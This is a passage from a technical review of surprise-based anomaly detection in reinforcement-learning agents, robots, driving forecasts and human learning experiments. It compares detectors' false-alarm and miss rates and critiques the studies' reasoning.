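For example, the correction turns a 60% detection rate with 44% false alarms into 29%. After correction, all settings of the running-average detector gave about the same threshold on Walker2d, a drift of 0.002 per step. An experimenter with 80 runs can use the correction to find where the drift begins to matter, but it doesn't help an overseer who has one run and one alarm.

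Even within a single run, prediction error can be higher during normal operation than after a fault. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) used the model-based agent DreamerV3 to predict 16 steps ahead and averaged the difference between prediction and outcome. In one test, a simulated robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. At step 480, they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint, which made the joint turn too far. The error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, but it had peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball normally. Any alarm threshold low enough to detect the faulty elbow would therefore also have caused a false alarm during the pickup.

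Domberg and Schildbach found clearer signals when they increased gravity by 50% for a walking figure and when they struck a real quadcopter with a broomstick. They show one run of each test and report no false-alarm or miss rates. They also state that some changes "could not be distinguished from noise" in the average error, although individual readings often showed them. In the arm, the largest discrepancy was in the rotation speed of the elbow itself. Monitoring each reading separately could catch such faults, but each extra monitor adds false alarms.

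### Scores that rise when nothing is wrong

Prediction errors often grow during a normal run, for example as a lander nears the ground. If an experimenter injects a fault partway through and compares a detector's scores before and after, the detector can seem to find the fault because its scores were rising anyway.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) removed this effect in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* by comparing scores at the same time step. For each run with a fault, they made a clean twin with the same random seed and compared the two runs' scores at step 300. The natural rise is the same in both, so any consistent difference comes from the fault.

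To measure the size of the illusion, they also labelled the part of clean runs after a fictitious fault as faulty. Eight of the fifteen detectors separated the two parts significantly, although no fault had occurred. In an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, a detector based on how fast nearby trajectories diverge had an AUROC of 0.90 without time matching and 0.54 with it. A pilot without matched times suggested that giving detectors the agent's actions would raise AUROC by 0.09, but the full experiment found a gain of 0.010.

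Hong saw the same instability with a CUSUM detector, which raised an alarm in more than 95% of runs without drift. Hong attributes these false alarms to the changing level of the model's errors. CUSUM assumes that normal scores keep a constant level, so when they rise naturally, it adds up the excess until the total passes the threshold.

### Fifteen detectors in six worlds

Mittag and colleagues compared their detectors in two classic control problems, three simulated walking machines and a small version of the game Breakout. They trained ten agents for each world and chose the severity of the faults before running any detector, so that the choice could not favour one detector over another. Four faults met their criteria in every world: random noise in the readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and an actuator that sticks.

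The strongest competing method was PEDM, an ensemble of networks that each forecast a distribution over next states. It draws samples from these distributions, and its score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample. This allows for noise, because samples from a wide forecast are spread out and one will probably fall near the outcome, but it should also make faults easy to miss when the forecast is too wide.

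Mittag and colleagues started from the problem that a large prediction error may mean a fault or just a transition that is hard to predict. Their detector, ACTI, has one network that predicts the next state and another that works backwards from the next state to the previous one. They reasoned that a difficult transition would be hard in both directions, so they subtracted one log-probability from the other:

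contrast = log q(next state | state, action) − log q(state | next state, action)

The backward model thus serves as the reference in a likelihood ratio. The score is then

score = average over the last 20 steps of | contrast − usual contrast at that step | / usual spread at that step

with the usual values taken from clean runs. The table gives averages over the four faults, five levels of severity and six worlds. "False alarms" is the share of clean steps above a threshold that catches 95% of faulty steps. The delay uses a different threshold, set so that about 5% of clean steps exceed it.

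| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Error of one forward network | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Distance from normal states (Mahalanobis) | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| CUSUM on the states | 0.740 | 50.5% | 182.5 |

Disagreement between networks did worse than the prediction error of a single forward network, as expected, because disagreement is computed without using the outcome. It can respond to a fault only if the fault brings the agent into situations where the networks' predictions differ.

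Even the best detector would raise false alarms often enough to be hard to use. With its threshold set for 95% detection, it flags about one clean step in eight. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean steps, a normal 1,000-step run contains about 50 flagged steps. These flags cluster because consecutive scores share most of their 20 steps, but an agent that stopped at each cluster would still stop often.

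Even in clean runs, the agents took random actions on 5% of steps or added small random changes to continuous actions, and the walking machines also had a little noise in their physics. Mittag and colleagues kept this noise small and constant across clean and faulty runs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detectors would work on a robot that moves between pavement and gravel.

### Which parts of the detector helped

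Mittag and colleagues then removed parts of the detector to see which ones helped. At the middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of judging each alone raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added about four steps to the delay. Using a separate baseline for each time step instead of one for the whole run raised AUROC by 0.009 and cut the delay by about 16 steps.

The backward model, which gave the method its name, did not help. A version with only the forward model had the same AUROC within experimental uncertainty, reacted about two steps faster, and did slightly better on an accuracy measure that gives more weight to the highest scores. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version and suggest that the baseline for each time step already removes much of the difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel.

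The forward-only score is Shannon surprise with the corrections described in earlier sections. It subtracts the normal level of surprise, divides by the normal spread, averages over time, and counts surprise that is too low as well as too high. Counting both directions also seems to matter for the contrast between the two models. On Breakout, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.922 when the researchers scored deviations in both directions, but 0.491 and 0.548 when they scored each direction alone.

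However, like the time-step thresholds for robot arms, these baselines suit only tasks where every run reaches the same stages at about the same steps.

### Faults that hardly raise the score

Three of the four faults in the main comparison add noise to the readings, set them to zero or shift them, all of which make the readings look abnormal. Mittag and colleagues had to leave out 15 of the 54 combinations of fault and world, often because the fault's effect did not grow reliably with severity. Another 15 combinations met their criteria only in some worlds, and several of these were much harder to detect.

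When the agent received its observations a few steps late, ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68 on LunarLander and Breakout, and detectors that use only single states were close to chance on LunarLander. A late observation still looks normal because it was correct a moment ago. In Acrobot, no detector had an AUROC above 0.65 for a fault that weakened movements only after certain actions. On LunarLander, no detector exceeded 0.73 for a slowly growing change in the dynamics.

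The latent-state alarm had similar gaps. When Zollicoffer and colleagues increased the damping, or resistance, in the joints of a four-legged machine, its AUROC was 0.51 for both the smaller and the larger increase. The quantile networks and the image comparison scored between 0.41 and 0.49, so all three methods performed at about chance or worse. The extra damping may have changed the machine's movements too little to stand out, or in ways the model already predicted poorly. The alarm also did poorly on weak noise in the readings of a walking figure, with an AUROC of 0.57 compared with 0.88 for the quantile networks.

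The alarm's accuracy also depends on the world model. In the game Freeway, the alarm had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all three changes when it used DreamerV2, but between 0.68 and 0.88 when it used a transformer-based world model. The researchers had to adapt the formula for the transformer-based model, and they suspect that this model had learned too little about rare situations in the game.

None of these experiments includes a wrong model that keeps the average surprise at its normal level, as with the robot that overshoots by 0.8 cm but scatters less. The forward-only score of Mittag and colleagues would miss that robot's fault. The average score is about 0.68 for a correct model with one reading and a bell-shaped forecast, and about 0.58 for the overshooting robot, so by this score the faulty run looks slightly more normal than a run with a correct model.

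A detector can also raise a correct alarm too late. Hong's one-legged machine, Hopper, fell about 25 steps after a drift of 0.05 per step began, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was already fragile, falling in about half of the runs with almost no drift.

### A disturbance that swings back and forth

Hong's most striking claim is that no detector can see a periodic disturbance. Instead of a steadily growing error, the readings received an error that swung between positive and negative values every 100 steps:

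steady drift: error = ε × t

periodic drift: error = ε × sin(2π × 0.01 × t)

where t counts the steps since the drift began and ε is its strength. With the steady drift, detection rose sharply from near zero to near 100% as ε increased. With the periodic drift, all the detectors stayed at about zero, even at the highest strength of 0.5. Hong explains that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so that the prediction error contains no trace of the disturbance.

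This explanation can't be right as it stands, because the detectors use the squared error. If the model's normal error is e and the disturbance adds g, the squared error is

(e + g)² = e² + 2eg + g²

The middle term cancels over a cycle, but g² is never negative and does not cancel. For a sine wave it averages ε²/2.

However, the steady drift is much larger than the periodic one. At ε = 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 after 700 steps, while the periodic drift never exceeds 0.01. The average of g² is more than 300,000 times larger for the steady drift. Hong reports that at this ε, the steady drift raised the power of the error signal on HalfCheetah to about 200 times its normal level, while the periodic drift left it about the same. The difference in size is enough to explain this result.

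Even the strongest periodic drift was small in most of the worlds. At ε = 0.5, the average of g² is 0.125. If Hong's baseline errors are averages over all the readings, as mean squared errors usually are, this disturbance raises the normal error by about 5% on HalfCheetah and Ant and 8% on Walker2d, which would be hard to detect.

The size of the disturbance doesn't fully explain why the detectors missed it. On Hopper, the same calculation gives an increase of more than four times the normal error, which the detectors should have caught. On HalfCheetah, the most sensitive settings detected a steady drift that reached only about 0.2 by the end of the run, but not a periodic one that reached 0.5. The world model receives the disturbed readings as input, so it may carry a slow swing over into its forecast. The remaining error would be only the change in the disturbance from one step to the next,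 which is at most 0.03 at ε = 0.5. Steady drift also changes little from step to step, but it eventually takes the readings outside the range the model learned.

The experiment shows that these detectors missed slow swings of up to 0.5 at one cycle length, which does not support Hong's conclusion that monitors based on prediction error absorb any disturbance that swings symmetrically around zero. A fairer test would match the two kinds of drift by their average squared size and try several cycle lengths. Testing whether successive errors are correlated, as in the test that catches the alternating source, might also detect a slow swing that the squared error misses.

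### Alarms on how much the agent can learn

Most of the scores so far ask how badly a forecast fits. The authors of *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang and colleagues, instead track how much the agent's situation x reveals about the outcome y. They estimate the mutual information between the two from the first n observations, add m new ones, and estimate it again:

mutual information surprise = estimate after n + m observations − estimate after n

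They prove that for a system whose true mutual information stays the same, the change should lie between limits of

log((n + m)/n) ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(n + m)/(n + m)

with a probability of at least 1 − ρ. The first term allows for the way in which the estimate grows with more data. The proof assumes that m is much smaller than n, and n much smaller than the number of possible values of x and y. An alarm goes off when the change leaves these limits in either direction.

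One experiment tested an alarm on the simple rule that y is the last digit of x. The agent first saw 100 examples with x between 0 and 30, and then the researchers changed the examples that followed.

| New data | Did the rule change? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Values of x up to 100 | No | No |
| The same point, a hundred times | No | Yes |
| Values of x up to 100, with random digits for y | Yes | Yes |
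| Values of x up to 500, all far from earlier ones | No | Yes |
| Random digits in the first 100 examples, then the rule | Yes | Yes |
| A new rule with new outputs for x above 30 | Yes | Yes |

The alarm went off in all three cases where the rule changed, but also in two of the three where it did not. Wang and colleagues intended this, since they want to detect when an agent is sampling badly as well as when the world changes. If the alarm is meant only to detect model failure, those two are false alarms.

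Only the third test involves noise. When random digits replaced a fixed rule, the mutual information fell below its lower limit, while the ordinary Shannon and Bayesian scores fluctuated without a clear trend. Any good monitor should have detected this change. The test doesn't show what happens when outcomes are random from the start and stay that way. In principle the alarm should then remain off, because the true mutual information doesn't change. Wang and colleagues list both "increased noise" and "process drift" as causes of a fall in mutual information, so the alarm doesn't show which of the two has occurred.

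The score can also miss a complete change of rule. In the last test, the new rule produced ten outputs that the agent had never seen. If the new rule had been 9 minus the last digit of x, it would have produced the same ten digits as before, equally often, and x would still determine y exactly. The true mutual information would remain log 10, although every old forecast for that region would be wrong. Mutual information is also unchanged, at zero, when a fair die becomes loaded to show only fives, because the situation gives no information about the outcome before or after the change.

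Wang and colleagues then used the alarm to manage sensors that estimate a changing map of simulated pollution. With one sampling method, the average error was 6.64 without any alarm, 1.60 with theirs, and 19.98 with an alarm on cumulative Shannon surprise, which went off constantly, discarding the older data each time. The Shannon alarm was a weak comparison because it added up raw surprise and went off at a total of 2.3 nats, without subtracting the surprise expected under a correct model. Each toss of a fair coin carries 0.69 nats of surprise, so even a perfect model of the coin would set off such an alarm on the fourth toss.

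### Discarding the surprising reading

A designer also has to decide how the agent should respond to a surprising observation. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses the same latent-state surprise as the alarm without a threshold, but treats high surprise as a sign that a sensor is probably faulty, so the agent ignores the sensor and keeps relying on its model. In the earlier study, which had the same first author, high surprise was taken to mean that the world had changed and that the agent should stop relying on its model.

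They tested the method in simulators of city driving and of robots that must avoid hazards. The agents had several sensors, or several representations of the same scene, and the researchers corrupted some of them with glare, random noise, blocked views or delays. When surprise was unusually high, the agent looked for the set of sensors with the lowest surprise:

chosen sensors = the subset that minimizes KL(state inferred with the subset ‖ forecast without any sensor)

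In the city driving tests, up to five sensors failed at once, and agents that could drop sensors lost less of their performance than those that could not. An agent with a single sensor can reject the whole observation and act on its own forecast.

The method is biased against informative sensors, because a sensor that reveals nothing cannot conflict with the forecast and so adds no surprise. If an agent watches the eight-sided die through a camera, each throw has 3 bits of latent surprise with the camera and none without it. An agent that always minimized surprise would therefore switch the camera off, even though it works perfectly. To limit this risk, the designers drop sensors only when surprise is abnormally high and include an option to mark some sensors as required.

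The tests could not show the harm of discarding a true observation, because the researchers corrupted only the sensors and left the simulated world unchanged. At least one sensor also kept working in every multi-sensor experiment. In the house with the burst pipe, the cleaning robot's camera would show water on the study floor, which its model predicts is dry. If the robot discarded the image because it was surprising, it would drive into the water at full speed.

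Comparing sensors could help to tell random noise from a wrong model. If the camera shows water but the wheels grip normally, the camera may be faulty. If the wheels slip as well, both sensors contradict the model in the same way, so the model is more likely to be wrong than the sensors. An agent with one sensor can't make this check within a single step, so it would have to take another reading or try a small, safe movement before deciding whether to trust the sensor or the model.

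## Evidence from people, road vehicles and robots

The simulated tests of alarms seldom varied how random the world was. Psychologists have varied this in laboratory tasks with people, where they control noise and change separately. Researchers have also tried surprise scores on recorded traffic and physical robots, where they have much less control over what causes a surprise.

### Dividing a surprise between noise and change

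In a typical task, a person tracks something that drifts, such as the position of a hidden animal, and sees only scattered readings of it. A reading far from the expected place may be scatter, which the person should mostly ignore, or it may mean that the animal has moved and the person should follow it. Psychologists call the scatter stochasticity and the drift volatility.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, which is the best way to track such a quantity when the amounts of noise and change are known. It keeps an estimate m, with a variance w that represents the learner's ignorance, and updates both after each reading o:

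learning rate α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

new m = m + α × (o − m)

new w = (1 − α) × (w + v)

Here v is the variance of the change in one step and s is the variance of the noise. A learning rate of 1 means replacing the estimate with the latest reading, and a rate near 0 means almost ignoring that reading. More change raises the rate and more noise lowers it.

A real learner has to estimate v and s as well. Both make readings harder to predict, so the size of the surprises cannot separate them, but their order can. If noise pushes one reading up, the next will probably fall back, whereas a real change persists. For jumps from one reading to the next,

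average squared jump = v + 2s

average product of neighbouring jumps = −s

A source with no change and a noise variance of 1.25 has the same average squared jump, 2.5, as a source with no noise and a change variance of 2.5. The correlation between neighbouring jumps is −0.5 in the first source and zero in the second. A difference of that size reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 16 jumps, so a learner can infer almost nothing about the cause of a single surprise from that surprise alone.

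### How underestimating one inflates the other

Earlier models of human learning usually estimated either noise or change and treated the other as known. Piray and Daw showed that a learner that does this attributes all the extra surprises to the one it estimates, even when the other caused them.

A simplified calculation gives the size of the effect. One learner assumes the noise variance is always 1, and another assumes the change variance is always 0.5. Each adjusts the other variance until it accounts for the average squared jump. The table gives the learning rate each settles on, using Piray and Daw's values for small and large noise and change.

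| True noise | True change | Best learning rate | Learner that assumes noise is 1 | Learner that assumes change is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.31 |

When the noise rises from 1 to 3, the best response is to lower the learning rate from 0.50 to 0.33. The learner that assumes constant noise raises the rate to 0.84 instead, so its estimate follows almost every random reading. The learner that assumes a constant rate of change makes the opposite mistake and lowers its learning rate when the world starts to change faster. Piray and Daw found the same reversals when they simulated their full model with one half disabled. These mistakes correspond to a monitor's false alarms and misses.

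Piray and Daw used the model to explain two old animal results that seem to conflict. In one, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Those that then had a few trials with the tone and no shock learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In the other, a cue brought a reward either every time or half the time, and then the rewards stopped. Animals gave up sooner if the reward had come every time. In the model, a sudden break in a stable pattern suggests change and speeds up learning, while steady irregularity suggests noise and slows it.

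Statistics partly explain the second result. If the reward has always come before, one missing reward is strong evidence that something has changed. When half the trials go unrewarded anyway, five missing rewards in a row still have a 1 in 32 chance of occurring. Any learner will therefore be slower to notice a failure in a noisy place, however well it tells noise from a wrong model.

These simulations reproduce results that other researchers had already published. They show that a learner of this kind could behave as the animals did, which is weaker evidence than a prediction tested on new data.

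### What people do when both vary

*Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity* (2024), also by Piray and Daw, reports two large experiments on people. Participants raised their learning rates when there was more change and lowered them when there was more noise, although they had to infer both from the outcomes alone.

In the preprint *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, Fang and Piray (2026) repeated the test online with 2,532 people. A hidden bird moved along a line and dropped bags of coins, and participants placed a bucket to catch them. The change came from the bird's movement, and the noise came from wind that blew the bags off course. Each person played four blocks, one for each combination of low or high change and low or high noise, without being told which was which. If the bucket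 was at 40, a bag landed at 50 and the player moved the bucket to 45, the learning rate for that move was 0.5.

On average, people again adjusted in the right directions, but individuals differed widely. From the reported statistics, the average response to more change was about a fifth of the standard deviation across individuals, and the average response to more noise was a little under half of it. If the responses are normally distributed, about 42% of participants moved their learning rate the wrong way when change increased, and about 33% did so when noise increased. Some of this variation is measurement error, because each person's learning rate in a block is estimated from a limited number of moves.

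Fang and Piray classed 526 participants as intact learners, who responded clearly and in the right direction to both noise and change. Another 349 mistook noise for change, and 315 mistook change for noise. The remaining 1,342 fitted none of these descriptions.

The sizes of these groups are weak evidence that distinct types exist, because the sorting rules could produce similar sizes without any types. Suppose the two responses vary independently along bell curves of equal width, and the cut-offs, which came from an earlier sample, equal this sample's averages. The rules would then put about 630 people in the intact group and about 330 in each of the other two, close to what Fang and Piray found.

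They also compared the groups' answers to psychiatric questionnaires. People who mistook noise for change scored higher on anxiety and depression, while people who mistook change for noise scored higher on gambling and other behavioural addictions. The effects were small. Across the whole sample, anxiety and depression scores explained about 0.5% of the variation in overall learning rate and had no detectable relation to how people responded to noise. The last result fits poorly with the idea that anxious people fail specifically at recognizing noise.

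In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning reached a less favourable conclusion about people in general. Their participants adapted well to change but systematically mistook noise for change. Pulcu and Browning compared them with degraded versions of an ideal Bayesian learner and concluded that people reason sensibly from a simplified picture of the uncertainty. One reviewer thought the researchers could have compared a wider range of models.

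The bird task may make noise and change easier to separate than they usually are, since its cover story describes the bird and the wind as two different things. Participants also know about every kind of surprise in the task. If the bags had started to land consistently to the left of the bird, the cover story would have been wrong, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would have noticed. The experiment is good evidence that people can separate noise from changes they expect, as an agent does when its model set includes the change.

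### Surprise signals in the brain

Several teams have looked for Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise as separate signals in the brain. In the card game described at the start, Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff scanned 29 people and found that activity in the insula and the striatum followed Shannon surprise. The rounds were independent and the players knew the deck, so an improbable card taught them nothing about later rounds. The brain therefore responds to unlikely events even when the person's model is right, and treating that response as a sign of a wrong model would produce false alarms.

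Loued-Khenissi and Preuschoff also cite three earlier imaging studies that linked the two kinds of surprise to different brain systems.

To study when surprise signals appear in the brain, Gijsen and colleagues recorded the brain's electrical activity in 40 people while giving them thousands of weak electrical pulses at the wrist. The pulses came in runs of the same strength, switching between two levels. From about 70 milliseconds after a pulse, the signal best matched confidence-corrected surprise, which is high when evidence contradicts a confident belief. Signs of Bayesian surprise appeared from about 140 milliseconds. Gijsen and colleagues suggest that the early signal might control how much the brain then revises its beliefs.

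The best-fitting learning model gave pulses gradually less weight as they got older. It had no mechanism for detecting change, although the experimenters had built hidden rule changes into the sequence. But the participants' only task was to count occasional triple pulses, so they had little reason to track the rule.

The evidence on which score the brain uses is also mixed. Gijsen and colleagues mention a reanalysis of other data in which Shannon surprise did better than the other scores throughout the response. The scores tend to rise and fall together, so they are hard to tell apart in noisy recordings.

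An alarm also has to stop the agent, and *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* (Wessel and Huber, 2019) reports a possible counterpart in people. The 55 participants had to respond to an arrow that appeared half a second after a green circle and a tone. In 10% of trials birdsong replaced the tone, and in another 10% an odd shape replaced the circle. Across participants, the brain's response to these cues was strongly correlated with its response to a stop signal in a separate task. Wessel and Huber take this as support for the theory that surprise automatically engages the mechanism that halts movement.

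The instructions had described only the circle and the tone, so the first birdsong contradicted what participants believed about the task. But it still gave the right timing for the arrow, so stopping would have been a mistake. A model with separate expectations for sight and hearing fitted the responses better than one with a shared expectation. With separate expectations, a person used to odd shapes would still find the first birdsong fully surprising. A robot with a separate monitor on each sensor would behave the same way.

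### Surprise scores on recorded traffic

In the Waymo study that introduced Residual Information, Dinparastdjadid and colleagues used a neural network trained on real driving to forecast where nearby vehicles would be. The network represents each vehicle's possible positions at a given moment as a mixture of several bell curves, which allows for different routes and for uncertainty about progress along each route. The forecast widens for times further ahead.

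This widening causes a problem for plain Shannon surprise. If the forecast for a car's position is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the road is divided into bins of width ε, a car exactly at the likeliest point scores

lowest possible surprise ≈ log₂ [ σ√(2π) / ε ]

With 10 cm bins, this floor is 3.65 bits when σ is 0.5 metres and 6.65 bits when σ is 4 metres. A car one metre (two standard deviations) from its expected position under the sharper forecast scores 6.53 bits, slightly less than a car exactly at its expected position under the vaguer forecast. The floor was easiest to see in the recording of a car that braked unexpectedly. Residual Information removes the floor by scoring the most likely outcome as zero.

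Dinparastdjadid and colleagues support that zero by citing a psychological study in which log₂(1 + highest probability − probability of the outcome) best matched people's own reports of surprise. This formula is unsuitable for positions on a road, because as the bins get narrower, every probability shrinks and the score goes to zero for all outcomes.

### Antithesis

Scores based on a car's present position are slow to react. A car that has braked at 6 m/s² for a fifth of a second is only 12 cm behind where it would otherwise have been, but if it keeps braking, it will be 4.3 metres behind one second later. A score that compares forecasts can therefore detect the braking sooner.

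Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied Bayesian surprise by computing the KL divergence between an old and a new forecast of the same future moment. Their measure is close to the version based on beliefs about hidden states, and it doesn't fade with experience.

The divergence between the old and new forecasts rises even when nothing odd has happened, because forecasts sharpen as the predicted moment approaches. If the new forecast has the same centre as the old one and half the width, the divergence is 0.46 bits. Similarly, a car on the motorway with its indicator on may be about to change lanes, or its driver may have forgotten to turn the indicator off. Neither would be unusual, but learning which is true changes the forecast a great deal.

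Antithesis is their repair. It counts only outcomes that the old forecast treated as unexpected and that have since become more probable:

Antithesis = sum over those outcomes x of P_new(x) × log₂ [ P_new(x) / P_old(x) ]

An outcome is "unexpected" if its Shannon surprise under the old forecast exceeds that forecast's entropy. Suppose the old forecast gives the car with the indicator a 49.5% chance of staying in lane, a 49.5% chance of changing lanes and a 1% chance of braking hard. Its entropy is 1.07 bits. Staying in lane has a surprise of 1.01 bits, so it is not unexpected, while braking hard is unexpected because it has a surprise of 6.64 bits. If the car clearly stays in lane, Bayesian surprise is 1.01 bits and Antithesis is zero. If it clearly brakes hard, both are 6.64 bits. Antithesis is also zero for the narrowing forecast.

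The entropy cut-off also has weaknesses. An earlier section described a correct model that gives one outcome a probability of 10% and 900 others 0.1% each. Each of the 900 has a surprise of 9.97 bits, which is above the model's entropy of 9.30 bits. All 900 therefore count as unexpected, and Antithesis is 9.97 bits in nine cases out of ten even though the model is correct. In the model of the eight-sided die, every face has a surprise equal to the entropy, so Antithesis is always zero and can't reveal a loaded die.

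Dinparastdjadid and colleagues illustrated all four scores on two events from Waymo's recordings. In one, a car suddenly cut in front of its neighbour, and in the other, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn. They expected each score to peak at the manoeuvre, and reported that Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise at other times.

The demonstration uses two events, both chosen because the manoeuvres were surprising, and sets no alarm threshold. It therefore gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary driving and no miss rate.

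The best settings also differed between the two events. The designer chooses how old the earlier forecast is and how far ahead both forecasts reach. An older forecast gave higher and earlier peaks in both events. But forecasting 0.2 seconds ahead gave the highest peak for the car that cut in and the lowest for the car that stopped, so tuning the score on either event alone would have produced a poor setting for the other.

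A high score can also come from either a strange driver or a poor forecast. The Waymo study treats the network as a stand-in for what a road user would expect, so a peak counts as odd behaviour by the other vehicle. If the network had never learned how lorries turn, an ordinary lorry turning would also produce a peak. For Waymo's purposes, combining surprise with other evidence would help. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a traffic conflict should require both surprise and closeness, since closeness alone can be deliberate, as when a cyclist passes just behind a moving car. They would also ignore surprising behaviour that cannot affect the driver, such as a sudden stop on a parallel road. A monitor that checks the network itself should keep those cases, because they can still result from a wrong forecast.

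### Likelihood alarms on robot arms

Robot researchers were using surprise alarms on physical machines before most of the simulated studies were done. In *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017) studied a two-armed robot that snapped together the parts of a camera. They divided the task into four skills, including approaching and inserting, and trained a separate hidden Markov model of the force readings in normal operation for each. These models assume that the robot passes through a series of hidden stages, each with its own pattern of readings.

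The monitor adds up the log-probability of the readings since the skill began. In normal runs this sum follows a similar curve each time, so the threshold follows the curve:

threshold at time t = μ_t − k × σ_t

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and spread of the sum at time t over the training runs. The alarm goes off when the sum falls below the threshold. Because each skill has its own curve, a rough insertion does not need the same threshold as a smooth approach. The alarm is one-sided, so it ignores readings that are more predictable than usual.

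The same models also had to recognize which skill the robot was performing, and their success depended heavily on model quality. A version that treated successive force readings as independent within each stage never recognized the insertion. A version that let each reading depend on the previous two, and also received the arm's position, recognized 95% of insertions.

The alarm test used 44 normal assemblies and 16 faulty ones. The more detailed models did best on a curve of detections against false alarms. With only 16 faults, detecting one more or one fewer changes the detection rate by about six percentage points. If the designers had used conformal calibration with the 44 normal runs, they could not have guaranteed a false-alarm rate below 2.2% per run.

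### False alarms after a restart

*Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2017), a second study from the same group, tested a Baxter robot that moved objects and opened a drawer while people bumped its arm. When the alarm went off, the robot returned to an earlier step and tried again. The sum of log-probabilities restarted with each new skill, and the researchers noticed that false alarms came soon after the restart.

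They traced this to the spread of the sum, which starts small and grows. If each reading contributes an independent variation of 1 unit, the sum has a spread of 2 units after four readings and 20 after 400, which is two seconds of data at their rate of 200 readings a second. With k = 3, the margin is 6 units at first and 60 later. If an arm starts from a slightly unusual position, the sum might drop by 10 units at once, which would set off the alarm at the fourth reading but not at the 400th. The wider margin also causes misses late in a skill, when a collision that lowers the sum by 30 units is well inside it.

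Wu and colleagues replaced the sum with the rate at which its distance from the threshold changes. In their later system, they simplified this to the change in the sum from one reading to the next:

L_t − L_(t−1) = log p(latest reading | earlier readings)

This is the negative of the Shannon surprise of the latest reading, so the repaired alarm no longer accumulates evidence and again judges one observation at a time. It works for collisions because they are violent. In one plotted task, normal values lay between 10 and 45, and collisions lowered them to between −100 and −1,000. An alarm with such a wide margin would probably miss a joint that was slowly wearing out.

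In the Baxter study's tests with repeated collisions during pick-and-place, 95% of alarms were correct and the monitor caught 84% of collisions. These figures match 37 correct alarms, two false alarms and seven missed collisions. The share of correct alarms was high partly because people bumped the robot so often. If collisions had been a hundred times rarer and false alarms had stayed as frequent, only about 16% of alarms would have been correct.

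Other researchers made the threshold depend on task progress instead of elapsed time. *Endowing Robots with Longer-term Autonomy by Recovering from External Disturbances in Manipulation* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of studies by Park and colleagues, some of them on robots that feed people. Park's monitors first grouped moments by task progress and gave each group its own threshold, then used a smooth curve to avoid sudden steps between groups. This avoids the problem clock-based thresholds have when a robot runs late.

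The later detector *Foresight*, described earlier, kept the moving threshold but chose its multiplier by conformal calibration.

### Trying again

The 2018 study also shows a practical way to separate chance from a lasting fault. A robot packed objects that a person placed beside it, and the researchers caused collisions, slips and missed grasps. The monitor kept working while the robot recovered from an earlier problem, which the Baxter system had not managed. It identified anomalies with an overall accuracy of 93%, counting both false alarms and misses as errors. The robot kept going in more than 82% of cases across all test conditions.

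The robot at first treated every anomaly as an accident and repeated the current step or an earlier one. If repetition failed, it treated the problem as persistent and asked a person to teach it a new movement. Repetition gives the robot a second outcome from nearly the same situation. If one attempt in twenty fails by chance and the attempts are independent, three in a row will fail by chance only once in 8,000 times, so three failures in a row are good evidence that the robot's plan no longer fits the world.

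The method works only where a failed attempt does little harm, and it is better at detecting faults that occur every time. The worn switch from earlier sections fails on one press in ten, so the press after a failure will work nine times out of ten, and the robot will usually record the failure as an accident.
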